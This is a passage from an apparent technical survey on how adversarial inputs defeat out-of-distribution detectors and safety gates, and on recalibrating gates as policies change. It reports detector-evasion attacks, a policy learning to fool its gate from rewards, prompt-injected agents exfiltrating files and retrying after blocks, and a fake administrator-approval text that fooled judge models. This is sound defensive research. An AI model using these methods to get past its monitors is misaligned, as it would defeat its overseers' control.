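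Real networks are more complicated than this, but an experiment in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) fits the explanation. The detector enlarged 32-by-32 images to 384 by 384 before scoring them. With a bound of 1/255, altering the enlarged images reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.41. Altering the small images before enlargement reduced it only to 0.93.

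### Early attacks on detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten methods for detecting altered images. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which method was in use. These attacks started from familiar images, while those in *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) started from unfamiliar ones, which an OOD detector is supposed to catch.

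The tests covered 11 networks trained on three image datasets. The detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered OOD images but missed up to 99.8% of altered ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier's average confidence on the example OOD images rose from 0.53 to 1.00 after the alterations. Some classifiers had been trained to resist altered familiar images, but attacks that started from unfamiliar images were up to four times as successful against them as attacks that started from familiar ones.

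Chen and colleagues used a bound of just 1/255. Their best standard detector on CIFAR-10 combined a corrected confidence score with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of other images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 4.17% of unfamiliar images without an attack and 99.02% with one. Chen and colleagues also altered the familiar images to make them look unfamiliar, so the second figure reflects attacks on both kinds of image.

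An attacker may be able to get past the detector by fooling only the classifier. Chen and colleagues also altered familiar CIFAR-10 images in this way, and the detectors flagged just 4–13% of them. The researchers argue that such images should count as familiar because their content hasn't changed. By that standard, a gate that measures only familiarity would be right to accept the image, even though the classifier's answer is wrong.

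Fort tested whether large pretrained networks had solved the problem. The detectors had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in the familiar dataset, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 different classes. Without an attack, the best detectors slightly outperformed people. The table shows AUROC before and after an attack with a bound of 1/255. The last four rows use smaller input images than the first four.

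| Detector | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, a model that matches images with words | 0.95 | Below 0.10 |
| Mahalanobis distance, two single networks | 0.97–0.98 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ensemble of both | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Relative distance, two single networks | 0.97 | 0.69–0.70 |
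| Relative distance, ensemble of both | 0.98 | 0.79 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated altered unfamiliar images as more familiar than real familiar ones. The relative distance, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole, was more robust. Averaging the scores of two networks was also more robust, even though the attacker targeted the average. But the relative distance helped much less when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, and its AUROC fell to 0.43. Fort also used one simple attack, with an arbitrary step size, on 128 images. A better attack could reduce these AUROCs further.

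### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors remain vulnerable to attackers who account for them. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from the same classifier: its overall confidence, how close its answer is to changing, and whether the answer stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. It was tested on four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images and attacks bounded at 4/255. Attackers who ignored the detector got 16–77% of images misclassified without being flagged, depending on the network. Those who accounted for it succeeded with 86–99%.

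The images altered to get past TriScore also got past five standard detectors at least 99% of the time. A second detector may therefore add little protection if it relies on the same network as the first.

Making the classifier more robust doesn't necessarily protect its detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports attacks that change CIFAR-10 images heavily. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attacker took it into account. The evasion also worked on a classifier trained to resist altered images.

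Adding random noise to images offers partial protection. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) scores 25 noisy copies of each image and uses the median, with a bonus for images whose scores vary little. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, attacks that disguised unfamiliar images reduced the AUROC of seven existing detectors to 0.03–0.20. The new method's AUROC was 0.51–0.59, only slightly better than chance.

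The noise also makes the detector less accurate when there is no attack. For one underlying score, a low noise level gave an AUROC of 0.91 without an attack and 0.19 with one, while the default level gave 0.85 and 0.54. The main attacks targeted the underlying score rather than the complete method, so these figures may overstate the method's robustness. In a small test at 4/255, though, attacking the complete method directly was slightly less effective.

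Other recent results depend heavily on the test:

- **A secret.** The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) caught 84–90% of attacks on three small image datasets. The attacker knew its design but not a secret string of bits, so the result says little about an attacker who has learned the secret.
- **Full knowledge.** *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a hardened detector against an attacker who could use every part of it. With a bound of 8/255, its AUROC was 0.55–0.67 on three datasets.
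- **Averages.** *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages results over five attacks and a test with no attack. A good average could hide a failure under the strongest attack.

Tests of robot monitors against an attacker who targets the monitor are hard to find. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several detectors of altered observations, including one for path planning whose detection rate stayed high as the size of the alterations varied. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses uncertainty to flag the time steps at which a hidden trigger that an attacker planted in a policy takes effect. The attacks in the paper target the policy rather than the uncertainty score.

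*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests alarms on a set of anomalies. It warns that alarms cannot guarantee safety and that publishing the anomalies allows later detectors to overfit to them. The image results are therefore the best available evidence for robots with cameras, but they are indirect.

### Training on worst-case inputs

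One defence is to train the detector on the most misleading changes that developers can find within the bound. Chen and colleagues' method, ALOE, does this for familiar and unfamiliar images at once:

$$
\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F_\theta(\tilde x+\delta),\, U\big)\Big].
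$$

Here $F_\theta$ gives the classifier's probabilities, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\epsilon$ is the bound on that change. The first term trains the classifier to label a familiar image $x$ correctly after the worst change. For an unfamiliar image $\tilde x$ after the worst change, the second term trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over all classes, as in the uniform distribution $U$.

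The table shows the share of unfamiliar images missed at thresholds that accept 95% of familiar ones. Both detectors also use the corrected confidence score.

| Familiar dataset | Outlier exposure, no attack | Outlier exposure, attack | ALOE, no attack | ALOE, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.02% | 14.1% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 99.0% | 4.5% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.6% | 99.5% | 58.5% | 88.5% |

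ALOE worked very well for traffic signs, which look quite different from the unfamiliar images in the test. On CIFAR-100, it still missed most altered images and did worse without an attack. The classifier's ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

The training has to include worst-case versions of the unfamiliar images. When Chen and colleagues altered only the familiar images during training, the detector missed 89% of attacked unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, compared with 54% for ALOE (both without the corrected score). A stronger attack than the one tested might succeed more often, so these figures are not guarantees.

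### Certified detection

A certificate covers every change within the bound, including those that no known attack would find. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) calculates the highest confidence that a classifier could have in any altered version of an unfamiliar image by tracking the range of values that each part of the network could take.

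Suppose a unit in the network calculates $2x_1 - 3x_2$ from two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.2. Its output is 0.4. If each pixel can change by up to 0.01, the output can change by up to 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so it must lie between 0.35 and 0.45. The next layer uses this range as its input, and so on to the end of the network. The final range is always at least as wide as the true range.

Training then reduces the upper limit on confidence for a large collection of unfamiliar photographs. For a picture of a chimpanzee, the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier provably has less than 22.7% confidence in any class, even if every pixel value changes by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence in the top class is 10%.

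The table compares methods with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, and the same bound of 0.01 (about 2.5/255). No attack within the bound can push a method's AUROC below its guaranteed AUROC.

| Training | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Worst-case training without certificates | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
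| Certified, easiest 80% of unfamiliar images | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Certified, all unfamiliar images | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Certification hardly affected how well the classifier labelled familiar images. Its main drawback was that the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images when there was no attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to photographs of CIFAR-10 classes among the supposedly unfamiliar training images, which forced the classifier to be less confident about familiar images too. The best guaranteed detection performance was still only slightly better than chance. Worst-case training did better under the attacks they tried but had no guarantee.

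The guarantees were much stronger on easier tasks. With house numbers as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 for a larger bound of 0.03. Classification accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than with outlier exposure.

The certificates cover only changes to unfamiliar images. An attacker could still alter a familiar image so that the detector rejects it or the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer.

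### Is a gate easier to secure than a policy?

A policy has to find a good action, while a gate only has to detect when something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a result that makes it less likely that this difference makes the gate easier to protect against attacks on familiar inputs.

The result concerns a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Call it robust at distance $\epsilon$ around an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the same correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

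1. Take an altered image $\hat x$ that is within $\epsilon/2$ of the original $x$, and run the classifier that can reject. If it gives a label, use that label. It must be correct because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it accepts, and use the label of $x'$. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and is accepted.
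3. Whichever $x'$ the search finds, its distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$. Its label must therefore be correct as well.

If the original system fails on a share $\beta$ of images at distance $\epsilon$, the new one fails on at most that share at distance $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

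The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any image if the classifier labels another image within $\epsilon/2$ differently. However, this detector may reject unaltered images wherever the classifier is not robust. In principle, the ability to reject therefore lets a system withstand changes up to twice as large, but going further would also require progress on robust classification.

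Tramèr's result can be used to check claims about detectors. One published detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between images. By Tramèr's result, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier at the time achieved 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that this is still a problem, because a detector may catch fixed attacks but fail once an attack targets its score.

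Certified results fit the theory closely. One detector had a certified accuracy of 37% for changes up to 8/255, and a classifier had 39% for changes up to 4/255.

The result is limited because its construction searches every nearby image, which is impractical for a neural network. A practical robust detector could therefore exist without a practical robust classifier. Tramèr replies that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The proof also requires a distance measure in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for patch attacks, which cover part of an image, doesn't have this property.

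More importantly for gates, the proof covers only altered versions of familiar images, which have a correct label, and not unfamiliar images, which should always be rejected. Bitterwolf and colleagues' classifier kept 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with certificates for unfamiliar images, while an earlier method that certified the labels of familiar images had only 71.2%, at a slightly smaller bound. Detecting unfamiliar inputs may therefore be easier to secure than classifying familiar ones correctly.

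In the proof, rejecting an unaltered image also counts as an error, so a gate that blocks 30% of ordinary inputs could be very secure without implying a classifier with more than 70% accuracy.

### From altered images to a guarded policy

Tramèr's argument seems to extend to a single decision by a guarded policy. Its three steps still work if the correct label is replaced with any action that is acceptable in the real situation. If the gate and policy together withstand sensor changes of size $\epsilon$, one could in principle build an ungated policy that withstands changes of size $\epsilon/2$. The argument doesn't cover a whole run, because each action affects what the sensors record next. One irreversible action can also make a run fail, so an attacker may need only a single false accept.

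A policy trained under a gate usually can't set each pixel in a camera image, as an image attacker can, because its actions affect the image only by moving the robot or other objects. A policy controlling a robot arm might set seven numbers at each step, compared with the 442,368 colour values in Fort's enlarged images. In the simple model above, coordinating seven values is only about 2.6 times as effective as changing them at random. This may be one reason why *FAITH*'s fixed filter held up so well on a system whose state was two numbers. An agent that writes long texts or programs controls far more values, so its position is closer to the image attacker's.

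However, a policy is not limited to small changes in its input. When a robot turns its camera or drives into another room, many pixels change by much more than 0.01. A certificate for small changes to the previous image does not cover the new one. A policy can also reach large regions where the gate is wrong, without the precise alterations that image attacks rely on.

Hiding the gate's internal workings gives limited protection in both cases. Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content-moderation service using only its outputs, and a policy in training can learn to fool the gate from its rewards alone.

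## Keeping a gate valid while the policy changes

Retraining a policy changes the actions and situations that its gate has to judge, so an error rate measured before the update may be wrong afterwards. Developers have both the old policy and the new one, so they can often calculate how the two differ, whereas they can't predict how a sensor will degrade. Several methods use that difference to correct a calibration before the new policy acts.

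### Feedback covariate shift

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of this problem from protein engineering. An engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model to predict brightness, and uses the model to search for a protein brighter than any she has measured. The model may well be wrong about the protein she picks, because the search leads away from the proteins in its training data.

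They call the general problem feedback covariate shift, which arises in three steps:

1. The training inputs come from some original distribution.
2. A model trained on those data determines a new distribution of inputs.
3. The test input comes from the new distribution, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

In ordinary covariate shift, the inputs also come from a new distribution, but that distribution doesn't depend on the training data.

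Split conformal calibration gives every old score the same weight. Fannjiang and colleagues instead give more weight to old examples that the new distribution is likely to produce:

$$
v(x; D) = \frac{\tilde p_D(x)}{p(x)}.
$$

Here $p$ is the density of the original inputs, and $\tilde p_D$ is the density of the inputs proposed by a model trained on data $D$. If the model is three times as likely to propose an input as the original process was to generate it, that example gets a weight of 3 before rescaling.

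Because of the feedback, slightly different training data would have led to slightly different proposals. So for each old example, the method swaps in the new one, retrains the model, and calculates how likely the retrained model would be to propose the removed example. This is practical for simple models such as ridge regression. With plenty of data, engineers can avoid retraining by keeping the calibration examples out of the training set, which reduces the problem to ordinary covariate shift.

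The first test used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with known brightness. Fannjiang and colleagues trained models on 96 to 384 variants, sampled new ones with a preference for high predictions, and calculated intervals meant to contain the true brightness 90% of the time. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage on the blue-fluorescence data never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But they widened as the preference for high predictions grew stronger. With few training examples and a strong preference, many intervals covered the dataset's whole brightness range, so they were correct but too wide to be useful.

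The second test used over 8 million measured sequences of proteins that form the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every setting, but at the boldest one, more than 17% of the designs got an infinite interval because the old data held too little evidence about them. A gate that got an infinite interval for an action would have to block it.

Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using the width of the intervals to decide how boldly to search. But the guarantee applies only to a design procedure chosen in advance. If engineers use the intervals to choose the procedure, the choice depends on the same data as the intervals, and the guarantee no longer holds.

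### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make that choice part of the calibration. Their method starts with a safe reference policy $\pi_0$, whose failure rate is acceptable, and an optimised policy $\pi_t$, whose failure rate is unknown. It limits how much more likely the agent can be than the safe policy to take an action.

#### The likelihood-ratio bound

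Let $\ell(x,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ fails in context $x$ and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of any new policy $\pi$ can be written as an average over the safe policy's actions:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\ell(x,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right].
$$

If the ratio is never above 4, the right-hand side is at most four times the safe policy's failure rate. So if the safe policy fails 0.5% of the time, the new one fails at most 2% of the time in the same contexts. We can apply this bound without knowing which actions fail or why.

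This bound holds no matter how strongly training favours a bad action. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example has a safe policy that takes the railway route once in 10,000 trips. A policy with a ratio of at most 4 takes it at most four times in 10,000, even if the railway earns the highest reward. A limit on KL divergence is weaker, because it can let a very rare action become 1,000 times as likely.

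The condition "in the same contexts" matters for agents that act repeatedly, because each action changes the next context. Developers can treat a whole run as one action, but the ratios for each step then multiply. With a ratio of 4 at each of ten steps, some runs could become about a million times as likely, and the bound would be useless.

The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every failing action becomes four times as likely. Records of the safe policy's behaviour give a better estimate. If that policy failed 5 times in 1,000 trials, and the new policy is half as likely to take each of the five actions that failed, the new policy's estimated failure rate is 0.25%.

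#### Why the boldest safe-looking candidate is a bad choice

If we estimate the failure rates of several candidate policies and deploy the boldest one that appears to be within the limit, its true failure rate may exceed the limit. Random error makes some estimates too low, and the candidates with those estimates are more likely to pass.

Suppose the limit is 2%, and ten candidates each have a true failure rate of 4%. If each is tested on its own 100 actions, it has a 23% chance of passing with no more than two failures. The chance that at least one candidate passes is about 93%, and any that passes fails twice as often as the limit allows. Reusing one set of calibration data for all ten makes their estimation errors similar, which lowers this chance, but selection still favours candidates whose failure rates are underestimated.

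#### Capping, redrawing and calibrating

Prinster and colleagues build a range of policies between the safe one and the optimised one by capping the likelihood ratio at $\beta$ and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$
\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big\{\pi_t(a\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big\}.
$$

The table gives a made-up example with three actions, where only C is unsafe.

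| Policy | A | B | C (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Cap of 1 | 66.7% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Cap of 4 | 38.5% | 57.7% | 3.8% |
| Cap of 20 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Optimised policy | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The agent can follow a capped policy by rejection sampling, without calculating the rescaled probabilities. With a cap of 4, it draws an action from the optimised policy, always accepts A or B, and accepts C 4% of the time, drawing again after each rejection. When the cap is small, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient. The acceptance step works like a gate that opens at random, and less often for actions the safe policy rarely took.

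The capped policy takes C 3.8% of the time because the agent redraws after a rejection. If it stopped instead, it would take C exactly 2% of the time, as one might expect from a cap of 4. Repeated proposals weaken other gates in the same way, but the calibration here accounts for redrawing because it uses the final, rescaled probabilities.

The method chooses the cap by starting at the smallest value, which reproduces the safe policy, and moving upwards. At each value, it reweights the recorded outcomes to estimate the capped policy's failure rate, then adds a term that assumes the next, unseen action has the worst possible outcome and the largest possible weight. The search stops just before the total first exceeds the user's limit $\alpha$.

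The direction of the search matters because the estimated risk doesn't always rise with the cap. Suppose the estimates for caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 1%, 1.5%, 2.4% and 1.8%, and the limit is 2%. Picking the largest cap that passes would give 8, though its estimate may be low by chance. Prinster and colleagues' method stops at 2 because the estimate for 4 is over the limit.

They prove that the average loss is at most

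$$
\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,
$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ limits the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example replaces another. The second term can be large. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 6.9%, not 2%. The proof also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute. In practice, the method treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

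#### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the search procedure without a changing policy. A filter removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, and the aim was to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can increase this share. If two of ten claims are false and the filter removes five true ones, the false share rises from 20% to 40%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the procedure kept the average false share at or below every target tested. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

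In the second test, a model repeatedly chose which records to learn from next. It preferred records it was uncertain about, and Prinster and colleagues designed the test so that these were often forbidden. With the limit set at 20%, their method controlled the share of forbidden choices on all three datasets, which covered robot-arm movement, aerofoils and healthcare use. The model's prediction error still fell, and in some cases it ended lower than with no limit.

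The third is closest to the problem of a policy optimised under a gate. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. After each round, the researchers retrained the model using feedback on its proposals. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept this share under control across rounds while the designs improved. Limiting the share to somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than setting no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit this loose makes sense when a failure wastes one evaluation, but not when it injures someone.

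#### What the method assumes

The safe policy's true failure rate must be within the user's limit. Any existing policy can serve as the safe policy if the user accepts its risk, including a learned imitation of a person. Cohen and colleagues' objection to imitators is weaker here because calibration measures the imitator's own failures. But a few hundred calibration examples are unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 actions.

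Developers must also be able to calculate the probability that each policy takes each action. The environment must respond to actions as it did before, and contexts must keep coming from the same distribution. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over contexts and calibration sets. It can support a decision to deploy a policy across many users, but it doesn't show that a particular action is safe.

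### Enlarging the safety margin with each update

Likelihood ratios don't work for a planner that always outputs a single path, because the old planner gives a new path a probability of zero. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead enlarges a safety margin by the largest effect a policy change could have on the outcome.

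The main example is a car driving near a pedestrian. The car stays out of a zone around the pedestrian's predicted path, and the radius of the zone depends on how far pedestrians usually stray from the prediction. But a new radius changes how the car drives and therefore how the pedestrian walks, which may change the radius the car needs.

The method begins with a radius known to be safe. In each episode, the car drives many times with the current policy, and conformal calibration gives the radius $q_j$ that this policy needs. The radius for the next policy is then

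$$
r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,
$$

where $\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$ is the largest change in any of the car's commands, and $\beta_T$ is the furthest that a change of one unit could move the pedestrian. (This $\beta_T$ is unrelated to the cap above.)

The next policy depends on the radius, so $r_{j+1}$ affects both sides of the equation. A computer can search for the smallest radius that satisfies it. There is also a direct formula if the commands change by at most $L_U$ for each unit of radius. Let $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$, and suppose $\kappa$ is below 1. When the calibrated radius is smaller than the current one, the update is

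$$
r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.
$$

In a quadcopter simulation, the first radius was 8 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6. A calibrated radius of 1.31 metres gives a next radius of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.8 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

#### Finding the sensitivity constant

The guarantee depends on $\beta_T$, which engineers can derive from Lipschitz constants. These constants bound how much the next state can change when the current state or command changes, and engineers combine the one-step bounds over the whole run. But the bounds depend on how the pedestrian reacts, which engineers rarely know, so they may have to estimate $\beta_T$ from data.

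Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, note that a constant derived this way grows exponentially with the length of the run. If a difference can grow by half every second, it can become 58 times as large in 10 seconds and over 3,000 times as large in 20. An estimate from data may be much smaller, but it adds some risk that the true constant is larger.

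#### A larger margin can make a controller less safe

The 2026 work applies the same update to control barrier functions. Here the margin $r$ allows for errors in the model of the system's motion. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example where setting $r$ to a conformal threshold, which seems a natural choice, makes a safe controller unsafe.

The system is safe while its position $x$ is at least 0. In the model, a positive command $u$ increases $x$, but the real position changes at a rate of $-(1+x)u$, so a positive command decreases it. The calibration policy always uses $u = -0.3$, which moves the system away from the boundary, so every calibration run is safe. The model's error in these runs is large, and calibrating for 90% of runs gives a margin of about 1.34.

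The barrier controller responds to this margin by pushing harder in the direction that is safe according to the model. At $x = 0.5$, its command is about +1.1, and the system moves quickly towards the boundary. The system leaves the safe set in almost every run, although only the policy has changed since calibration, and the model, starting positions and environment are the same.

#### Results with enlarged margins

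In the car simulation, the predictor deliberately ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car. With the enlarged margin, the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted zone in at least 90% of runs, as required, and the radius settled at about 0.78. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated after each episode without the added margin, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the zone fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the policy had stopped changing much. Calibrating only once also gave a share near zero.

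The other tests were easier. A quadcopter flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions, and all four calibration rules prevented collisions. In the 2026 tests, a simulated vehicle crossed a maze with 17 obstacles. The target was to keep the model's error within the margin in 90% of runs. The error stayed within it in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with repeated calibration, and 99.8% with the enlarged margin. All three rules kept the vehicle safe in every run, so the experiment supports the claim about coverage but doesn't show a safety benefit.

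The proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ to be below one third. The maze test met this condition with $\kappa = 0.3$. The quadcopter test did not, so its radius wasn't guaranteed to settle, although it did. The safety guarantee for each update doesn't require this stricter condition.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots. Each type of robot has its own margin, and the user can allow a set number of robots to exceed theirs. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so each mission counts as one calibration example. If no new set of margins satisfies the conditions, the team returns to its cautious starting margins.

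#### Recalibrating until the behaviour settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) leaves out the sensitivity constant. Its method deploys a policy, recalibrates the policy's margin on the resulting data, and repeats until the margin nearly stops changing. Averaging each new margin with the previous one prevents sudden jumps. The process converges if each round's changes are smaller than the previous round's, and the safety guarantee applies once it has.

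The table shows results for simulated vehicles crossing paths. "Missed" is the share of positions outside the predicted zone, and a successful run reaches the goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Missed, two vehicles (target 15%) | Success | Missed, three vehicles (target 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
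| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating only once made the zones too large with two vehicles, which caused deadlocks, and far too small with three. A policy change can therefore make an old threshold wrong in either direction.

Repeated recalibration did better overall but was not fully reliable. With three vehicles, the version without retraining slightly exceeded its target, and its zones began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued the process. Early rounds also carry risk. In the two-vehicle test, the version with retraining missed 16% of positions in its first calibrated round, and 3% of runs ended in a collision.

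### Why logs from an ungated agent can mislead

A gate also changes the agent's behaviour by blocking actions, even if nobody retrains the policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) studies this effect in language-model agents that use tools such as email and payments. A separate judge model scores the risk of each tool call, and the gate blocks calls with high scores.

Suppose two agents receive a malicious message with instructions to email a confidential file to a stranger. Without a gate, both send it at once, and their logs are identical. When a gate blocks the email, one agent gives up and the other tries to upload the file instead, so the first needs one correct block and the second needs at least two. Ray proves that no method using only ungated logs and the judge's scores can always determine how much blocking an agent will need.

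The best decision rule also depends on what happens after the gate blocks an action. Ray calculated the lowest achievable blocking cost exactly for a small two-step model in which the agent can retry and at most 5% of episodes may be unsafe. It was 0.55 for a gate that remembered the whole episode, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for a fixed threshold.

#### The closed-loop reruns

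Ray then ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without gates, for 949 episodes per condition. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text from tools can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.7% | 25.4% | None |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |
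| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |

The gate with the smaller judge stopped most attacks, largely by blocking most calls. The other gate had little effect on completed tasks, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

A separate rerun compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Removing actions from an otherwise unchanged run could not make a new attack succeed, so Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate to changes in the agent's later behaviour. Chance may explain some of them if the agent's outputs also vary at random between runs.

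#### Calibrating the judge

Ray also calibrated 23 judges on short instructions from the benchmark, 35 of which were malicious. With a 5% limit on missed attacks, every judge's threshold blocked every instruction. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each calibration used half of the data, and 17 or 18 malicious examples are too few for a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

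A developer could prepare for attacks on the judge by tightening the limit on missed violations, much as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge a margin. If the judge may miss 1% of violations at each step and an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, the developer calibrates to 0.6%. But this requires a proven upper bound on the attacker's effect. When Ray added a short text claiming an administrator's approval, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Ray tested only that threshold, so the result doesn't show whether a tightened limit would work.

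### Choosing between the designs

The right method depends partly on what developers know about the new policy and how the environment reacts to it.

| Design | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Policy change permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Fannjiang and colleagues) | Known input distributions; the same relation between inputs and outcomes | Average coverage for a procedure chosen in advance | Any change within the range of the original distribution, but intervals may become infinite |
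| Conformal Policy Control | A safe policy, computable likelihoods and stable contexts | Average loss near the limit, if the cap is stable | Up to the calibrated cap |
| Enlarged margins (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | A safe first margin and a limit on how strongly outcomes react | A stated safety rate after each update, with high confidence | As long as a plan exists that respects the larger margin |
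| Repeated recalibration (Binny and Dixit) | Reactions weak enough for the process to settle | A stated safety rate once it has settled | Gradual change, with no guarantee on the way |
| Closed-loop reruns (Ray) | A realistic test environment | None beyond a measured rate for the policy and gate tested | Any, but each change needs a new test |

Conformal Policy Control suits language models that give short answers, because developers can calculate the probability of each answer. It is harder to use for a long series of tool calls, where the ratios multiply and earlier calls change later contexts. Enlarged margins suit robots with smooth dynamics and short planning horizons. Neither approach has a good way to handle an agent that discovers a new kind of action, except to keep the agent close to its old behaviour.

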